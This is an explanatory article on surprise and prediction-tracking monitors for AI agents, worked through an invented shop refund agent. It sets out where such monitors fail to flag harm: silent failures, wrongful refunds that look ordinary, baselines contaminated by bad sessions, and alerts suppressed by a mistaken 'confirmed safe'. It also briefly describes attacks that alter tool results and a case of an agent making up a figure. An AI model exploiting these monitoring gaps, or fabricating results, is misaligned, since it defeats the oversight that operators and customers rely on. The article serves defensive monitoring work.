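# Surprise signals and prediction tracking for monitoring AI agents: what they detect and what they miss

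## What surprise monitoring is

Surprise monitoring is a way of supervising an AI agent while it works. A program forecasts what the agent will do next, or what a tool will return, and raises an alarm when what happens differs from the forecast by more than a set amount. The program builds a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal behaviour, from records of past sessions that went well, so it doesn't need a list of things that can go wrong.

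Surprise monitoring is appealing largely because it costs less than the standard way to supervise an agent, in which a second language model, called a model judge, reads every step and gives a verdict. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that this kind of judging costs more than running the agent itself, while the paper's own surprise monitor scores a step in about 200 microseconds. Whether such a monitor is worth using depends on how closely surprise tracks failure.

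### Agents, steps and traces

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal a user sets. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) represents a tool call as a pair consisting of the chosen tool and its input. The environment responds to the call with a result or an error message. When the agent calls no tool, its action is a reply in ordinary language.

An invented online shop has a refund agent with four tools: `search_orders` looks up a customer's purchases, `read_policy` fetches the shop's rules, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_email` writes to the customer. A customer complains that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent calls `search_orders` and gets back order 4417, one $38 kettle delivered six days ago. It calls `read_policy` for damaged goods, which returns a rule allowing a full refund within 30 days. It calls `issue_refund` for $38, which returns "paid", and then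 calls `send_email` to tell the customer.

A step is one call and its result, and a trace is the time-ordered record of a session's steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) also includes the agent's written reasoning in the trace when the system records it. The onset is the step at which a session starts to go wrong.

### Surprise as a number

*When to Intervene?* describes the agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the trace so far. A monitor estimates that distribution, and the estimate can be crude. Suppose the shop's engineers take 1,000 healthy sessions and count which call came right after the first `read_policy`. It was `issue_refund` in 700 sessions, `send_email` in 250 (the agent turned the customer down), another `search_orders` in 48, and another `read_policy` in 2.

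The surprise of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p, measured in nats. After the policy lookup, a refund has a surprise of −ln 0.70 = 0.36, an email 1.39, a new order search 3.04 and a repeated policy lookup 6.21. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of the step probabilities into a sum. The surprise of a whole session is therefore the total of its steps' surprises, provided that each probability takes the earlier steps into account.

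Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, trace this quantity to Good's "log scores" of 1952 and the word "surprisal" to Tribus in 1961. Recent monitors use it almost unchanged. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating AI risk over time, computes it for each new interaction. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) averages it over the words and word fragments in a written log of one employee's day.

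For numeric measurements, engineers more often use a scaled prediction error. If `search_orders` takes 0.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then a call that takes 1.6 seconds is four standard deviations above the average, and squaring gives a score of 16. At every step, Dubey's monitor predicts several dozen measurements, divides each error by the usual size of such errors in healthy runs, squares the result and keeps the largest score.

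The two definitions rank events in the same order when the data follow a normal distribution, because −ln of the density is then half the squared scaled error plus a constant. Hyndman and Frazier show that a surprisal test reduces to the z-score test in that case. They also show cases where the two definitions disagree. Suppose half of the order searches come from a cache in 0.1 seconds and half from the database in 0.9 seconds. A search that takes 0.5 seconds matches the average, so its scaled error is zero, but a score based on the estimated density flags it because hardly any healthy search takes about that time.

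### What to predict, and who predicts it

A monitor can forecast the agent's next action, the result of a tool call, or the time and cost of a step. These are different forecasting problems, so a monitor that is good at one may be useless at another.

In a narrow job, an agent's next action can be very predictable. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested a language model on a retail customer-service benchmark in which the agent either calls one of 16 tools or replies to the customer. Just after an order lookup, the model's median entropy (average surprise) over those 17 options was about 0.005 nats, against a maximum of 2.83, which corresponds to more than 99.9% of the probability on a single action. However, the sessions up to that point replayed the benchmark's reference solutions, which are tidier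 than live traffic.

Xu and colleagues also scored the surprise of the tool's result, first given only the tool's schema, which describes the form of a valid result, and then given the whole session so far. When they replaced the order lookup's result with an error message, its surprise under the schema rose in all 53 tasks. When they instead replaced the payment identifier with a well-formed one that did not belong to the customer, the schema score barely changed, so a monitor that checks only the form of a result would have missed the swap. The difference between the two scores gave a clue. Every genuine result was less surprising given the session than given the schema alone, and this drop was smaller for the false record in 30 of the 31 tasks where the true identifier had already appeared in the session.

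Time and cost are the easiest signals to record. Dubey's measurements include how long a step took, how long its output was and whether it produced an error. A refund agent stuck repeating the same search can show up in these figures without anyone reading the customer's complaint.

The forecast can come from the agent or from an outside predictor, which is usually a statistical model that engineers fit on past traces. If they fit the model only on healthy sessions, it is a one-class monitor, as Dubey's is.

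The agent can also state its own forecast before it acts. In *EvoBelief* (2026), a system in which agents learn rules about their environment, the model writes down the expected outcome of a drafted action, the observable change that should follow, and whether the action is feasible. After the action, the model reports whether the forecast matched, and ordinary code determines whether that verdict counts as evidence for or against a rule. Prediction tracking means recording a forecast before each step and comparing it with what happens, whether the forecast comes from the agent or another predictor.

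The meaning of an alarm depends on the predictor. An outside model scores how unusual a session is compared with other sessions, so a correct response to an odd request can score high. If the agent states its own forecast, the monitor can instead check the agent's reading of the situation against what happens. For example, if the refund agent forecasts "paid" and the tool returns "already refunded", the mismatch shows that the agent was wrong about the refund's status. But if the agent misreads the policy and issues a refund it shouldn't, it will forecast "paid", the tool will pay, and the mistake will raise no alarm because the forecast was correct.

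### Where the idea comes from

Factories were the first to use surprise monitoring. In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from a target until the running total passes a limit. It can therefore detect a slight but lasting shift in a production line even when no single measurement looks odd. In their 1993 textbook on change detection, Basseville and Nikiforov count quality control among the field's earliest applications. They also warn that operators quickly stop using a monitor that raises frequent false alarms, which applies to every later version of the method.

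Control engineers replaced the fixed target with a running forecast. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covers statistical tests on the prediction errors of a filter, a model that tracks a machine from its measured outputs. In the procedure Willsky (1984) describes in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, the engineer designs a filter on the assumption that nothing has failed, uses it to predict the next output from earlier ones, and subtracts the prediction from the real output. The difference, called the residual, should stay small while nothing has failed. Willsky judges how well a filter is tracking by the squared error divided by its expected variance. Dubey's 2026 monitor computes essentially the same quantity for language-model agents.

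Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model brought the approach into computer security, using statistical profiles of how users normally behave. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), the closest ancestor of today's agent monitors, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored programs instead of users. A Unix program acts on its machine through system calls, such as those that open, read and close files, much as an agent acts through tools. For the mail program sendmail, they recorded which calls followed which within a short window during normal runs, then counted the pairings in new runs that were not in the record. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

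A set of 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls, but the healthy record contained only about 1,500 distinct entries. Forrest and colleagues left out the parameters of each call. That omission would matter for the refund agent, because a monitor built the same way would treat a refund of $38 and a refund of $3,800 as the same step.

Security engineers call this approach anomaly detection and distinguish it from misuse detection, which matches known bad patterns. A misuse rule for the shop might block any refund larger than the order total. Such a rule is precise and easy to explain, but it misses failures that nobody wrote a rule for. Anomaly detection flags whatever departs far enough from the baseline, including failures that nobody foresaw and harmless behavior that nobody had seen before. Forrest and colleagues note that defining normal too narrowly produces false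 alarms, while defining it too broadly lets real intrusions pass. Many systems of their time already combined anomaly and misuse detection.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the shop tests its monitor on 250 past sessions that staff have labelled by hand.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Healthy sessions | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Recall is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy sessions that it flags, 10 of 200, or 5%. Operators often choose this rate in advance as a false-alarm budget and set the alarm threshold to meet it. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, 30 of 40, or 75%.

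The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, here 50 of 250, or 20%. Test sets tend to contain a high share of failures. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated the share of attacks or anomalies in published evaluations. For a single detector, Skynet, that share ranged from 16.5% to 59.0%. Precision drops when failures are rarer than in the test set, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

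AUROC measures how well the scores rank sessions, without requiring a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be nearly useless as an alarm. On 1,882 traces from another research project, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 but flagged only 4.8% of the failures when false alarms were limited to 5%.

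### Surprising and harmful

Every surprise monitor assumes that bad behaviour is unusual and that unusual behaviour is bad often enough to be worth checking. Forrest and colleagues explicitly assumed that healthy programs make locally consistent sequences of system calls, and that exploiting a security hole produces some unusual ones. They had good reason to expect the consistency, because most program code is static and its system calls are at fixed places in the code. A language-model agent has no such fixed places. Any regularity in its behaviour comes from its instructions and from how similar its tasks are, and it has to be measured for each deployment.

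An agent can behave badly without doing anything unusual. Suppose the refund agent misreads a delivery date, refunds $38 for a kettle that is well outside the 30-day limit and sends a polite email. The calls, the amount and the timing are all ordinary. This is a silent failure, a session that misses its goal without an error, a crash or any other visible sign. Dubey shows a real case in which an agent made up a figure and the monitor's running score stayed flat. A deterministic check, a fixed program that traces every stated figure back to a tool result, caught it. Forrest and colleagues expected a similar gap in their own method, which they said would probably miss an intruder who logs in with another user's account.

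The other half fails whenever something rare is acceptable. If the manufacturer recalls the kettle, the refund agent may refund 60 customers in one morning, though none of them complained. No past session looks like that, but every refund is correct. The developers of these scores are mostly careful not to equate a high score with wrongdoing. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* notes that a high score means only that the model predicted the text badly, and does not necessarily indicate malicious intent. *CENTRY* treats a high score as a reason to investigate further.

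The size of a surprise doesn't reliably indicate the size of the harm, even among events worth investigating. When Forrest and colleagues tested a successful sendmail break-in that abused an old mail alias, 0.3% of the call pairings were abnormal, using a window of six calls. A break-in attempt that failed because the machine was already patched scored 1.7%. A forwarding loop, in which two mailboxes kept sending each other the same message with no attacker involved, scored 1.8%. An operator checking these events from most to least surprising would have reached the successful break-in last.

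## Recording tool calls and building a baseline

A surprise monitor bases its forecasts on a log of past sessions, and it can't detect a failure that doesn't show up in the log. Before scoring anything, engineers have to decide which details of each tool call to keep and how to summarize thousands of calls as a baseline.

### What to log for each call

Eight fields cover most of the information a monitor can use. The middle column gives example values for the refund on the cracked kettle.

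| Field | Example | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `issue_refund` | A tool the job doesn't need, or a loop of identical calls |
| Arguments | order 4417, $38 | The wrong customer, or $3,800 in place of $38 |
| Result | "paid" | A corrupted record, or a refund the shop had already paid |
| Error flag | none | A broken tool, or badly formed calls |
| Latency | 1.1 seconds | An overloaded service, or hidden retries |
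| Output length | 4 characters | An empty result, or a dump of many customers' records |
| Position in session | third call | A refund before any order lookup, or a session that drags on |
| Agent and model version | agent 2.3, model name | A change in behaviour that began with an update |

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for most of these. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a record for each tool call with the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, if it failed, the type of error. Recording of arguments and results is off by default because both may contain sensitive information. The *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's version, an identifier for the conversation, the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), the model requested and the model that answered.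 The last two fields will differ if a provider answers with a different model from the one requested.

The two optional fields, the text of the arguments and the text of the responses, may be the most valuable for catching attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers to separate healthy sessions from sessions in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, its output or both. On tasks not in the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.64 when given only the tool names, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of each response. With the text of the arguments and responses, they reached 0.89. The text would probably help less with other kinds of failure, since these attacks changed the text itself. The attacks also all targeted one model, while the healthy sessions came from eight, so a classifier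 could have scored well partly by recognising how that model writes.

A shop that doesn't want customers' details in its monitoring data can keep sensitive content in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference in the log, as OpenTelemetry suggests. It could also log values computed from the arguments, such as the refund as a share of the order total, and leave out the customer's name.

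The origin of a tool call's argument can matter as much as its value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that blocks actions unlike those in known legitimate sessions, records whether each value came from the user's prompt or from a tool's output, and whether that output came from a trusted source. An order number returned by `search_orders` is ordinary, but an email address that first appeared in a retrieved document is more suspicious, even if it is well formed.

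The error flag is easy to record but gives weaker evidence than one might expect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stopped the agent at its second tool error or badly formed call. This rule fired 139 times with a precision of 85%, while 56% of all answers were wrong. This rule and a second one together stopped the agent on 186 tasks. A control agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 expected from stopping at random. The monitor as a whole therefore did not pick out the tasks that the agent tends to fail.

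Some fields can be left out of the log. Dubey recorded how uncertain the model was about the words it produced, but removing those measurements did not change AUROC. This helps operators whose model provider doesn't disclose them. Dubey also left clock-time latency out of the released monitor because it depends on the machine. Tool results are needed, however, because the monitor could not check any result missing from the log. Very short results also contained too little text for it to detect garbling.

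### Statistics for each tool

The simplest baseline records how often the agent calls each tool, how often the tool fails, and how much its latency and output length vary. Engineers usually compute the error rate over a sliding window of the most recent calls, so that months of old successes don't hide a new fault. For latency and output length, medians and high percentiles are more reliable than means and standard deviations, which a few very slow calls or long outputs can inflate. Taking logarithms also helps, as Dubey does for latency.

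Each tool should have its own set of these figures. For example, after the baseline period, the shop's engineers might fix a timeout in the order search in the same week that the payment provider starts rejecting some refunds, while the number of calls to each tool stays the same.

| Tool | Calls | Errors in the baseline period | Errors in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | 4,000 | 120 (3%) | 40 (1%) |
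| `read_policy` | 2,400 | 24 (1%) | 24 (1%) |
| `issue_refund` | 2,700 | 27 (1%) | 107 (4%) |
| `send_email` | 3,900 | 39 (1%) | 39 (1%) |
| All tools | 13,000 | 210 (1.6%) | 210 (1.6%) |

Refunds now fail four times as often, but the overall error rate hasn't changed. The example is contrived so that the two changes cancel exactly. But without the improvement in the order search, the overall rate would still only have risen from 1.6% to 2.2%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad week.

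A sliding window that pools calls to all tools can also miss one failing tool. zeph_tools' *anomaly.rs* (2026), a file in an open-source code library, keeps one window for all tools. By default it covers the last 10 calls, gives a warning when at least half of them are errors or blocked calls, and gives a critical alert at 80%. It does nothing when the window has fewer than three calls. Only about one in five of the refund agent's calls is a refund, so a payment tool that failed every time would produce about two errors in ten calls, too few to trigger a warning unless the agent kept retrying. A separate window for `issue_refund` would show a 100% error rate after three refunds, although it would take longer to collect three calls.

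### Which tool follows which

Per-tool figures ignore order. A transition table adds it by counting, for each tool, which tool the agent called next. The refund agent's database connection also exposes a fifth tool, `export_customers`, which downloads the whole customer list and which no refund requires. This is the row for `search_orders`, built from 4,000 calls:

| Next tool | Count | Share | Share with add-one smoothing |
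|---|---|---|---|
| `read_policy` | 2,400 | 60% | 59.95% |
| `issue_refund` | 1,000 | 25% | 24.99% |
| `send_email` | 560 | 14% | 14.01% |
| `search_orders` | 40 | 1% | 1.02% |
| `export_customers` | 0 | 0% | 0.025% |

The zero probability in the last line gives an export infinite surprise, so after one export no later step could change the session's score. The data also don't justify a zero. If the calls were independent, 4,000 of them without an export would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,300.

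Add-one smoothing deals with this by adding one to the count for each of the five possible next tools. The total becomes 4,000 + 5 = 4,005, and the probability of an export becomes 1/4,005, or 0.025%. The probabilities of common transitions barely change.

The same correction works badly in a row with few calls. Suppose the agent has used some other tool only five times, and `send_email` came next every time. Smoothing then gives `send_email` 6/10 and each of the other four tools 1/10. An export after this rarely used tool would look 400 times as likely as an export after an order search, only because the shop has less data about it. Real behaviour may also be missing from a small record. If a transition happens 1% of the time, a record of 40 calls will contain no example of it about two times in three.

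Most agents have rows like this. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) built a transition table from 173,846 calls. The 20 most common tools made up 99.3% of them, leaving about 1,200 calls for all the other tools together. According to the paper, an agent calls a specialist tool only when a question needs it, so a rare transition may still be useful. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) left out any action with fewer than 20 occurrences and estimated a separate table for each of ten simulated worlds to see how much the numbers varied. A monitor can't leave out rare tools, since an attacker may use one, but it can treat their rows as uncertain and rely on a fixed rule for dangerous tools.

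Smoothing also works only for tools on the engineers' list. One kind of detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* counted a session's calls to each tool seen in training, so a session that used only new tools became a row of zeros, the same as a session with no calls. An extra column for "any other tool" avoids this.

A transition table can show a change that overall call counts would obscure. In *EATS* (2026), a paper on medical agents, researchers gave an agent evidence about how reliable its tools were for each case. Before it had this evidence, the agent followed 29% of its calls to a tool named Vqa with a call to another tool, Cls. Afterwards that share fell to 16%, while the share of Vqa calls followed by another Vqa call rose from 5% to 18%. Every other transition changed by less than 5 percentage points.

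### How predictable real agents are

A transition table is useful only if the current step helps predict the next one. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) measured this on 10,515 runs in which four agents checked warnings from code-scanning software. Dar sorted the steps into 29 behaviours, such as reading the flagged code or recovering from an error, and tested the predictions on runs not used to build the table. Knowing the current behaviour cut the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3. Also knowing the previous behaviour cut it by at most another 0.02 bits.

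Bits measure the same quantity as nats, but with base-2 logarithms. An uncertainty of 4.2 bits is like a choice among about 18 equally likely options, and 3.3 bits is like a choice among about 10. The table therefore reduced the uncertainty but still left many plausible next steps. The refund agent's `search_orders` row has an uncertainty of only 1.4 bits, equivalent to fewer than three options, because that agent's job is much narrower.

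The tiny gain from looking one step further back suggests that engineers can start with a simple table. The gain may be small partly because the data are thin, since 29 behaviours make 841 possible pairs and the study's 87,140 steps average only about 100 per pair. History may still be useful in other settings. In the retail test by Xu and colleagues, a language model with access to the entire session predicted the next action with near certainty. The tasks also differed, but much of that certainty probably came from the customer's request and the tool results, which a table of labels leaves out.

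Normal behaviour also differs greatly between jobs. The refund agent follows one order search with another only 1% of the time, so a repeated search might point to a loop. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents and found that they followed 81.5% of codebase searches immediately with another search. They ran a terminal command immediately after only 8.0% of their edits, so a careful agent that ran the tests after every edit would look unusual.

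### One baseline or several

Dar's results suggest dividing the data by task first. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between two runs' mixes of behaviours averaged 0.58 when different models worked on the same warning, but 0.29 when one model worked on two different warnings, which is close to the 0.23 for unrelated runs. The runs that were least likely under each agent's own transition table mostly involved unusual files, such as tests and templates, and most of them ended in a correct verdict. A single baseline for all tasks would have flagged these runs because their subject was uncommon.

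Zavrak's experiments show how strongly tool use identifies the task. The classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks scored 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data. Much of the higher score came from recognising the tasks. A shop that tests its monitor on familiar kinds of complaint would get a similarly inflated score.

How an agent reacts to a failed call still depends on its model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adjusted the same call (55% of the time), while DeepSeek R1 usually switched to another tool (60%). With a baseline built from both models, either reaction would look normal for either model. Dubey found that healthy data has to come from the same temperature, set of tools and latency conditions as the live agent, so baselines go out of date when those conditions change.

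Each split leaves less data per table. If the shop divided its 4,000 order searches evenly among 20 types of complaint, each type would have 200, and a 1% transition would appear about twice. The engineers can supplement a sparse table with proportions from the overall table. Suppose a new type, warranty claims, has had 30 order searches, all leading to `read_policy`. Add-one smoothing would put the probability of a direct refund at 1/35, or 3%. If the engineers instead added 20 imaginary calls in the proportions of the overall table, five of them would lead to refunds, and the probability would be 5/50, or 10%. The imaginary calls matter less as real warranty claims accumulate. Any split has to use something the system knows at the start of a session, such as the category the customer picked, because the monitor needs a baseline before the agent makes its first call.

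### Choosing healthy sessions

A one-class monitor learns from healthy sessions, so someone has to decide which sessions were healthy. The agent's own report of success is a poor guide. *CURA* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen, sets the threshold using only successful runs and reports that the agent's completion reports were unreliable when runs failed. The shop would do better to use outcomes, such as whether the refund matched the policy on audit and whether the customer wrote again within a month. Such checks are slow and expensive, but a baseline doesn't always need many sessions. Dubey puts the minimum for that monitor at 15 healthy runs. A transition table needs far more if some transitions are rare. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of metrics for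 each agent.

Strict selection can cause false alarms. Sessions that end well and quickly tend to be the easy ones. If the engineers keep only those, the baseline will not include the agent's correct handling of a difficult complaint, with three order searches and two looks at the policy, and the monitor will raise an alarm when this happens live.

Loose selection lets bad behaviour into the data, and the damage depends on how often that behaviour occurs. If one of the 4,000 order searches had led to a customer export, the smoothed probability of an export would be 2/4,005, or 0.05%, and another export would still be extremely surprising. If a faulty instruction had caused 40 exports, the probability would be 1%, and an export would look as normal as a second order search. Direct refunds are a more realistic worry than exports. A quarter of order searches lead straight to `issue_refund`,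 and the agent may have skipped the policy in some of those sessions. The transition counts don't distinguish them from sessions in which it read the policy earlier.

Engineers can find some bad behaviour by reading the sessions behind the rare cells. The 40 repeated order searches are few enough to check by hand, which would show whether they come from 40 customers with two orders each or from one session stuck in a loop. Common bad behaviour is harder to find this way, because there are too many sessions to read and nothing about them looks odd. Engineers can remove those sessions before fitting the baseline by applying a fixed rule, such as "no refund without a policy lookup earlier in the session".

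### Microsoft Entra's agent baselines

Microsoft Entra, a service for managing logins and access rights, lets companies give each AI agent its own identity, as they would an employee, and builds a baseline of the agent's normal activity. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed six reasons for marking an agent as risky. Two depend directly on the agent's own history: it accesses resources it doesn't usually access, or it signs in more often than usual. The other four are a failed attempt to reach something the agent has no permission for, a sign-in on behalf of a user already marked as risky, a match with known attack patterns, and an administrator's confirmation that someone has compromised the agent. All six detections ran offline, so they reported risks after the event and didn't stop the access as it happened.

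New agents have no history to compare with. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), in June Microsoft documented a "Learning Mode", which suppresses behavioural alerts for agents with too little recorded activity, including those returning after inactivity. A separate detection runs alongside it to catch agents that are malicious from the start. For human users, Microsoft's check for implausible travel has a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. An agent might log in ten times within a few minutes, so a learning period based on login counts alone could end before the agent had met many different situations. The refund agent could use a similar agent's table and tighter fixed rules, such as a low limit on refunds, until it had enough sessions of its own.

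Administrators' decisions affect what Entra flags later. If an administrator marks a flagged agent as "confirmed safe", Entra avoids flagging similar activity in future. Choosing "dismiss risk" also clears the alert, but Entra can still flag similar activity. An administrator who chooses "confirmed safe" by mistake therefore makes Entra less likely to flag the same behaviour again.

Entra's detections use identity events, such as sign-ins and access requests, not the content of the agent's work. If the customer list were a separate resource with its own permissions, the refund agent's first export could count as unfamiliar access. If the list were in the same database as the orders, the agent would already have access, and the export might create no new identity event. Entra's detections would not distinguish a $3,800 refund on a $38 kettle from a correct one, because the agent would sign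 in to the same payment service with the same permissions in both cases.

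## Turning predictions into a surprise score

The refund agent's transition table already gives every possible next tool a probability, and a logarithm turns that probability into a score. Here is the row for `search_orders` in bits, where each extra bit means half the probability:

| Next tool | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| `read_policy` | 60% | 0.74 |
| `issue_refund` | 25% | 2.00 |
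| `send_email` | 14% | 2.84 |
| `search_orders` | 1% | 6.64 |
| `export_customers` | 0.025% (smoothed) | 11.97 |

The first four rows use the raw shares, since smoothing changes them by less than 0.04 bits.

Suppose a customer complains about a kettle delivered 50 days ago, and the agent refunds it straight after the order search. The refund breaks the 30-day rule, but it scores 2 bits, like every other direct refund. Suppose the shop also adds a new tool, `track_parcel`, and the agent uses it to find a delayed delivery. With six possible next tools, add-one smoothing gives this harmless first use a probability of 1/4,006, which scores about 12 bits. Any threshold low enough to flag the wrongful refund would also flag the parcel lookup. A threshold of 2 bits would catch the refund, but it would also raise an alarm after 40% of order searches.

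The engineers can improve the score by including the call's arguments. The surprise of a call is then the surprise of the tool plus the surprise of its arguments given that tool. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 direct refunds in the baseline were for items delivered more than 30 days earlier. The lateness of such a refund adds 6.64 bits, for a total of 8.64, which is more than a repeated search but less than the parcel lookup. Even this improvement requires the engineers to know that the time since delivery matters, and in that case a fixed rule against late refunds is simpler. Including every argument would make every call look extremely surprising, because almost all order numbers are new.

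### Forecasting measurements with a fixed network

A transition table handles categories such as tool names. For latencies, output lengths and text, engineers need a predictor that works with numbers. Dubey describes each step with 43 numbers in three channels. The first has 32 numbers that represent the text of the step's output, computed by hashing overlapping three-character sequences, which requires no language model. The second has four numbers that summarise how improbable the agent's words were under its own model. The third holds metadata: the type of action, the logarithm of the latency, the output length and an error flag. Later versions add tool results to the text and use up to 60 numbers, including some that describe retries and the content of results.

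Each channel has its own echo-state network, a recurrent network with random connections that nobody trains. The network keeps a state, h, which works as a fading memory of the session:

> h(t) = (1 − α) h(t−1) + α tanh(W h(t−1) + V x(t))

Here x(t) is the channel's list of measurements at step t. The random matrix W mixes the old state, and the random matrix V feeds in the new measurements. The function tanh squeezes each value to between −1 and 1, and α sets how fast the old state fades. The forecast for the next step is a weighted sum:

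> x̂(t+1) = A [h(t); x(t); 1]

The brackets join the state, the current measurements and the constant 1 into one list. The matrix A, the readout, is the only part the program learns. Because the forecast is linear in A, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) finds A in a single calculation. Dubey fitted the readout in 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU, a recurrent network in which training adjusts all the connections.

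The surprise score then compares the forecast with what happened:

> q(t) = (1/K) Σₖ maxᵢ [(x̂ₖᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)) / σᵢ]²

K is the number of random networks that make forecasts in parallel, and x̂ₖᵢ(t) is network k's forecast for measurement i. The scale σᵢ is the usual size of the error for that measurement. Dubey measures σᵢ on healthy sessions left out of the fitting, because errors on the fitting data are too small, and using them as the scale would inflate every live score.

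Taking the largest squared error keeps one bad reading from being averaged away. If one of the 32 text measurements is four standard deviations off and the other 31 are one off, the average squared error is only 1.5, but the largest is 16. But longer lists produce higher scores by chance. With independent, normally distributed errors, a healthy step would typically score about 5.3 in the 32-number channel and 2.0 in the four-number channel. Dubey therefore standardises each channel's score before adding it up over the session, and uses the channel with the highest total.

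In Dubey's simulations, treating the channels separately in this way mattered more than the choice of network. A GRU with the same treatment did better than the echo-state network, whose main advantage is that an operator can refit it in seconds.

Dubey fits the readout only on healthy sessions, partly because labelled failures are scarce. Including failures could also make them harder to detect. The next step of an agent stuck repeating an order search is easy to forecast, so if the fitting data contained many such loops, the network could learn to forecast them, and a new loop would score as normal. Failures in the data used for σᵢ would have a similar effect by increasing σᵢ, which lowers every later score.

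### How much Dubey's data can support

Dubey's corpus has 2,823 sessions in 25 datasets. The agents ran in three frameworks: custom code, LangGraph and AutoGen. Three of their models ran locally (two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B), and the fourth was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. All four are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, whose sessions may be longer and go wrong in different ways.

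The study is a single-author preprint, and Dubey describes its data inconsistently. He counts 770 sessions with real tools in the introduction, says in a later section that every session used them, and mentions mock tools among the limitations. In a shorter abstract, Dubey also reports an AUROC of 0.872 on the 2,823 sessions, but in the full paper that figure comes from a simulator that generates the measurements without running a language model. The results on recorded sessions are lower on average and vary widely between datasets.

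Dubey found that the second channel, the word probabilities, added nothing to AUROC on four of the datasets. Removing the channel there changed the share of detected failures by only 0.002. A model's surprise at its own words differs from a monitor's surprise at a step, since a model can write a false figure while giving every word a high probability.

### Distance from a healthy average

A monitor can also skip forecasting and ask how far a step lies from the average healthy step. Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the way measurements vary together:

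> D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the step's list of measurements, and μ is their average over healthy steps. Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. The ᵀ turns a column into a row so that the product is a single number. If healthy steps follow a normal distribution, ranking steps by D² gives the same order as ranking them by surprise, as with a single scaled error.

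Long order histories take longer to load, so suppose the latency and output length of `search_orders` have a correlation of 0.8. A call that is two standard deviations slower than average and returns a result two standard deviations longer than average has a D² of 4.4. If an equally slow call returns a result two standard deviations shorter than average, its D² is 40. Slow calls and short results are each fairly common, but a slow call that returns very little is rare and may point to a fault.

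The method needs only μ and Σ, and Dubey estimates that it takes about a fiftieth of the computation the echo-state network needs. However, 43 measurements have 946 variances and covariances, so a small record of healthy behavior gives an unreliable estimate of Σ. The distance also ignores the order of steps, so if the refund agent repeats an ordinary search ten times, each search can look normal.

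That weakness matters most in long sessions. In Dubey's 1,002 sessions with injected failures, the echo-state monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures than the Mahalanobis monitor when at most three steps followed the onset, and 40 points more when at least nine did. Part of this gap arose because the echo-state monitor, unlike the Mahalanobis monitor, added up surprise over several steps. In AFTraj-2K, an outside benchmark that Dubey also used, at most three steps followed the onset in 61% of failures, and at least nine did in only 7%.

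Averaged over Dubey's datasets, a variant of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.807 and the echo-state network had 0.802. The Mahalanobis variant takes less compute, so it is a sensible place to start for a refund agent that makes four or five calls per session.

Distance can work better on data from inside the model. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used the agent's activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these just before each action and calculated

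> z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where h is the list of activations, μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations in successful sessions, and d is the length of the list. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, so z is a kind of average distance in standard deviations. It ignores correlations, which avoids estimating millions of covariances. The score of a session is the highest z among its steps.

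On 660 airline and retail customer-service sessions, this score reached an AUROC of 0.787, while the same approach applied to the session text reached only 0.551. Counting steps reached 0.716, because failing agents tended to work longer, and that is within the 95% interval for the activations (0.708 to 0.857). The advantage over step counting was clearer in retail, the setting closest to the refund agent, where activations reached 0.794 and step counts 0.585. A step count is a sensible first comparison for any shop considering a learned monitor.

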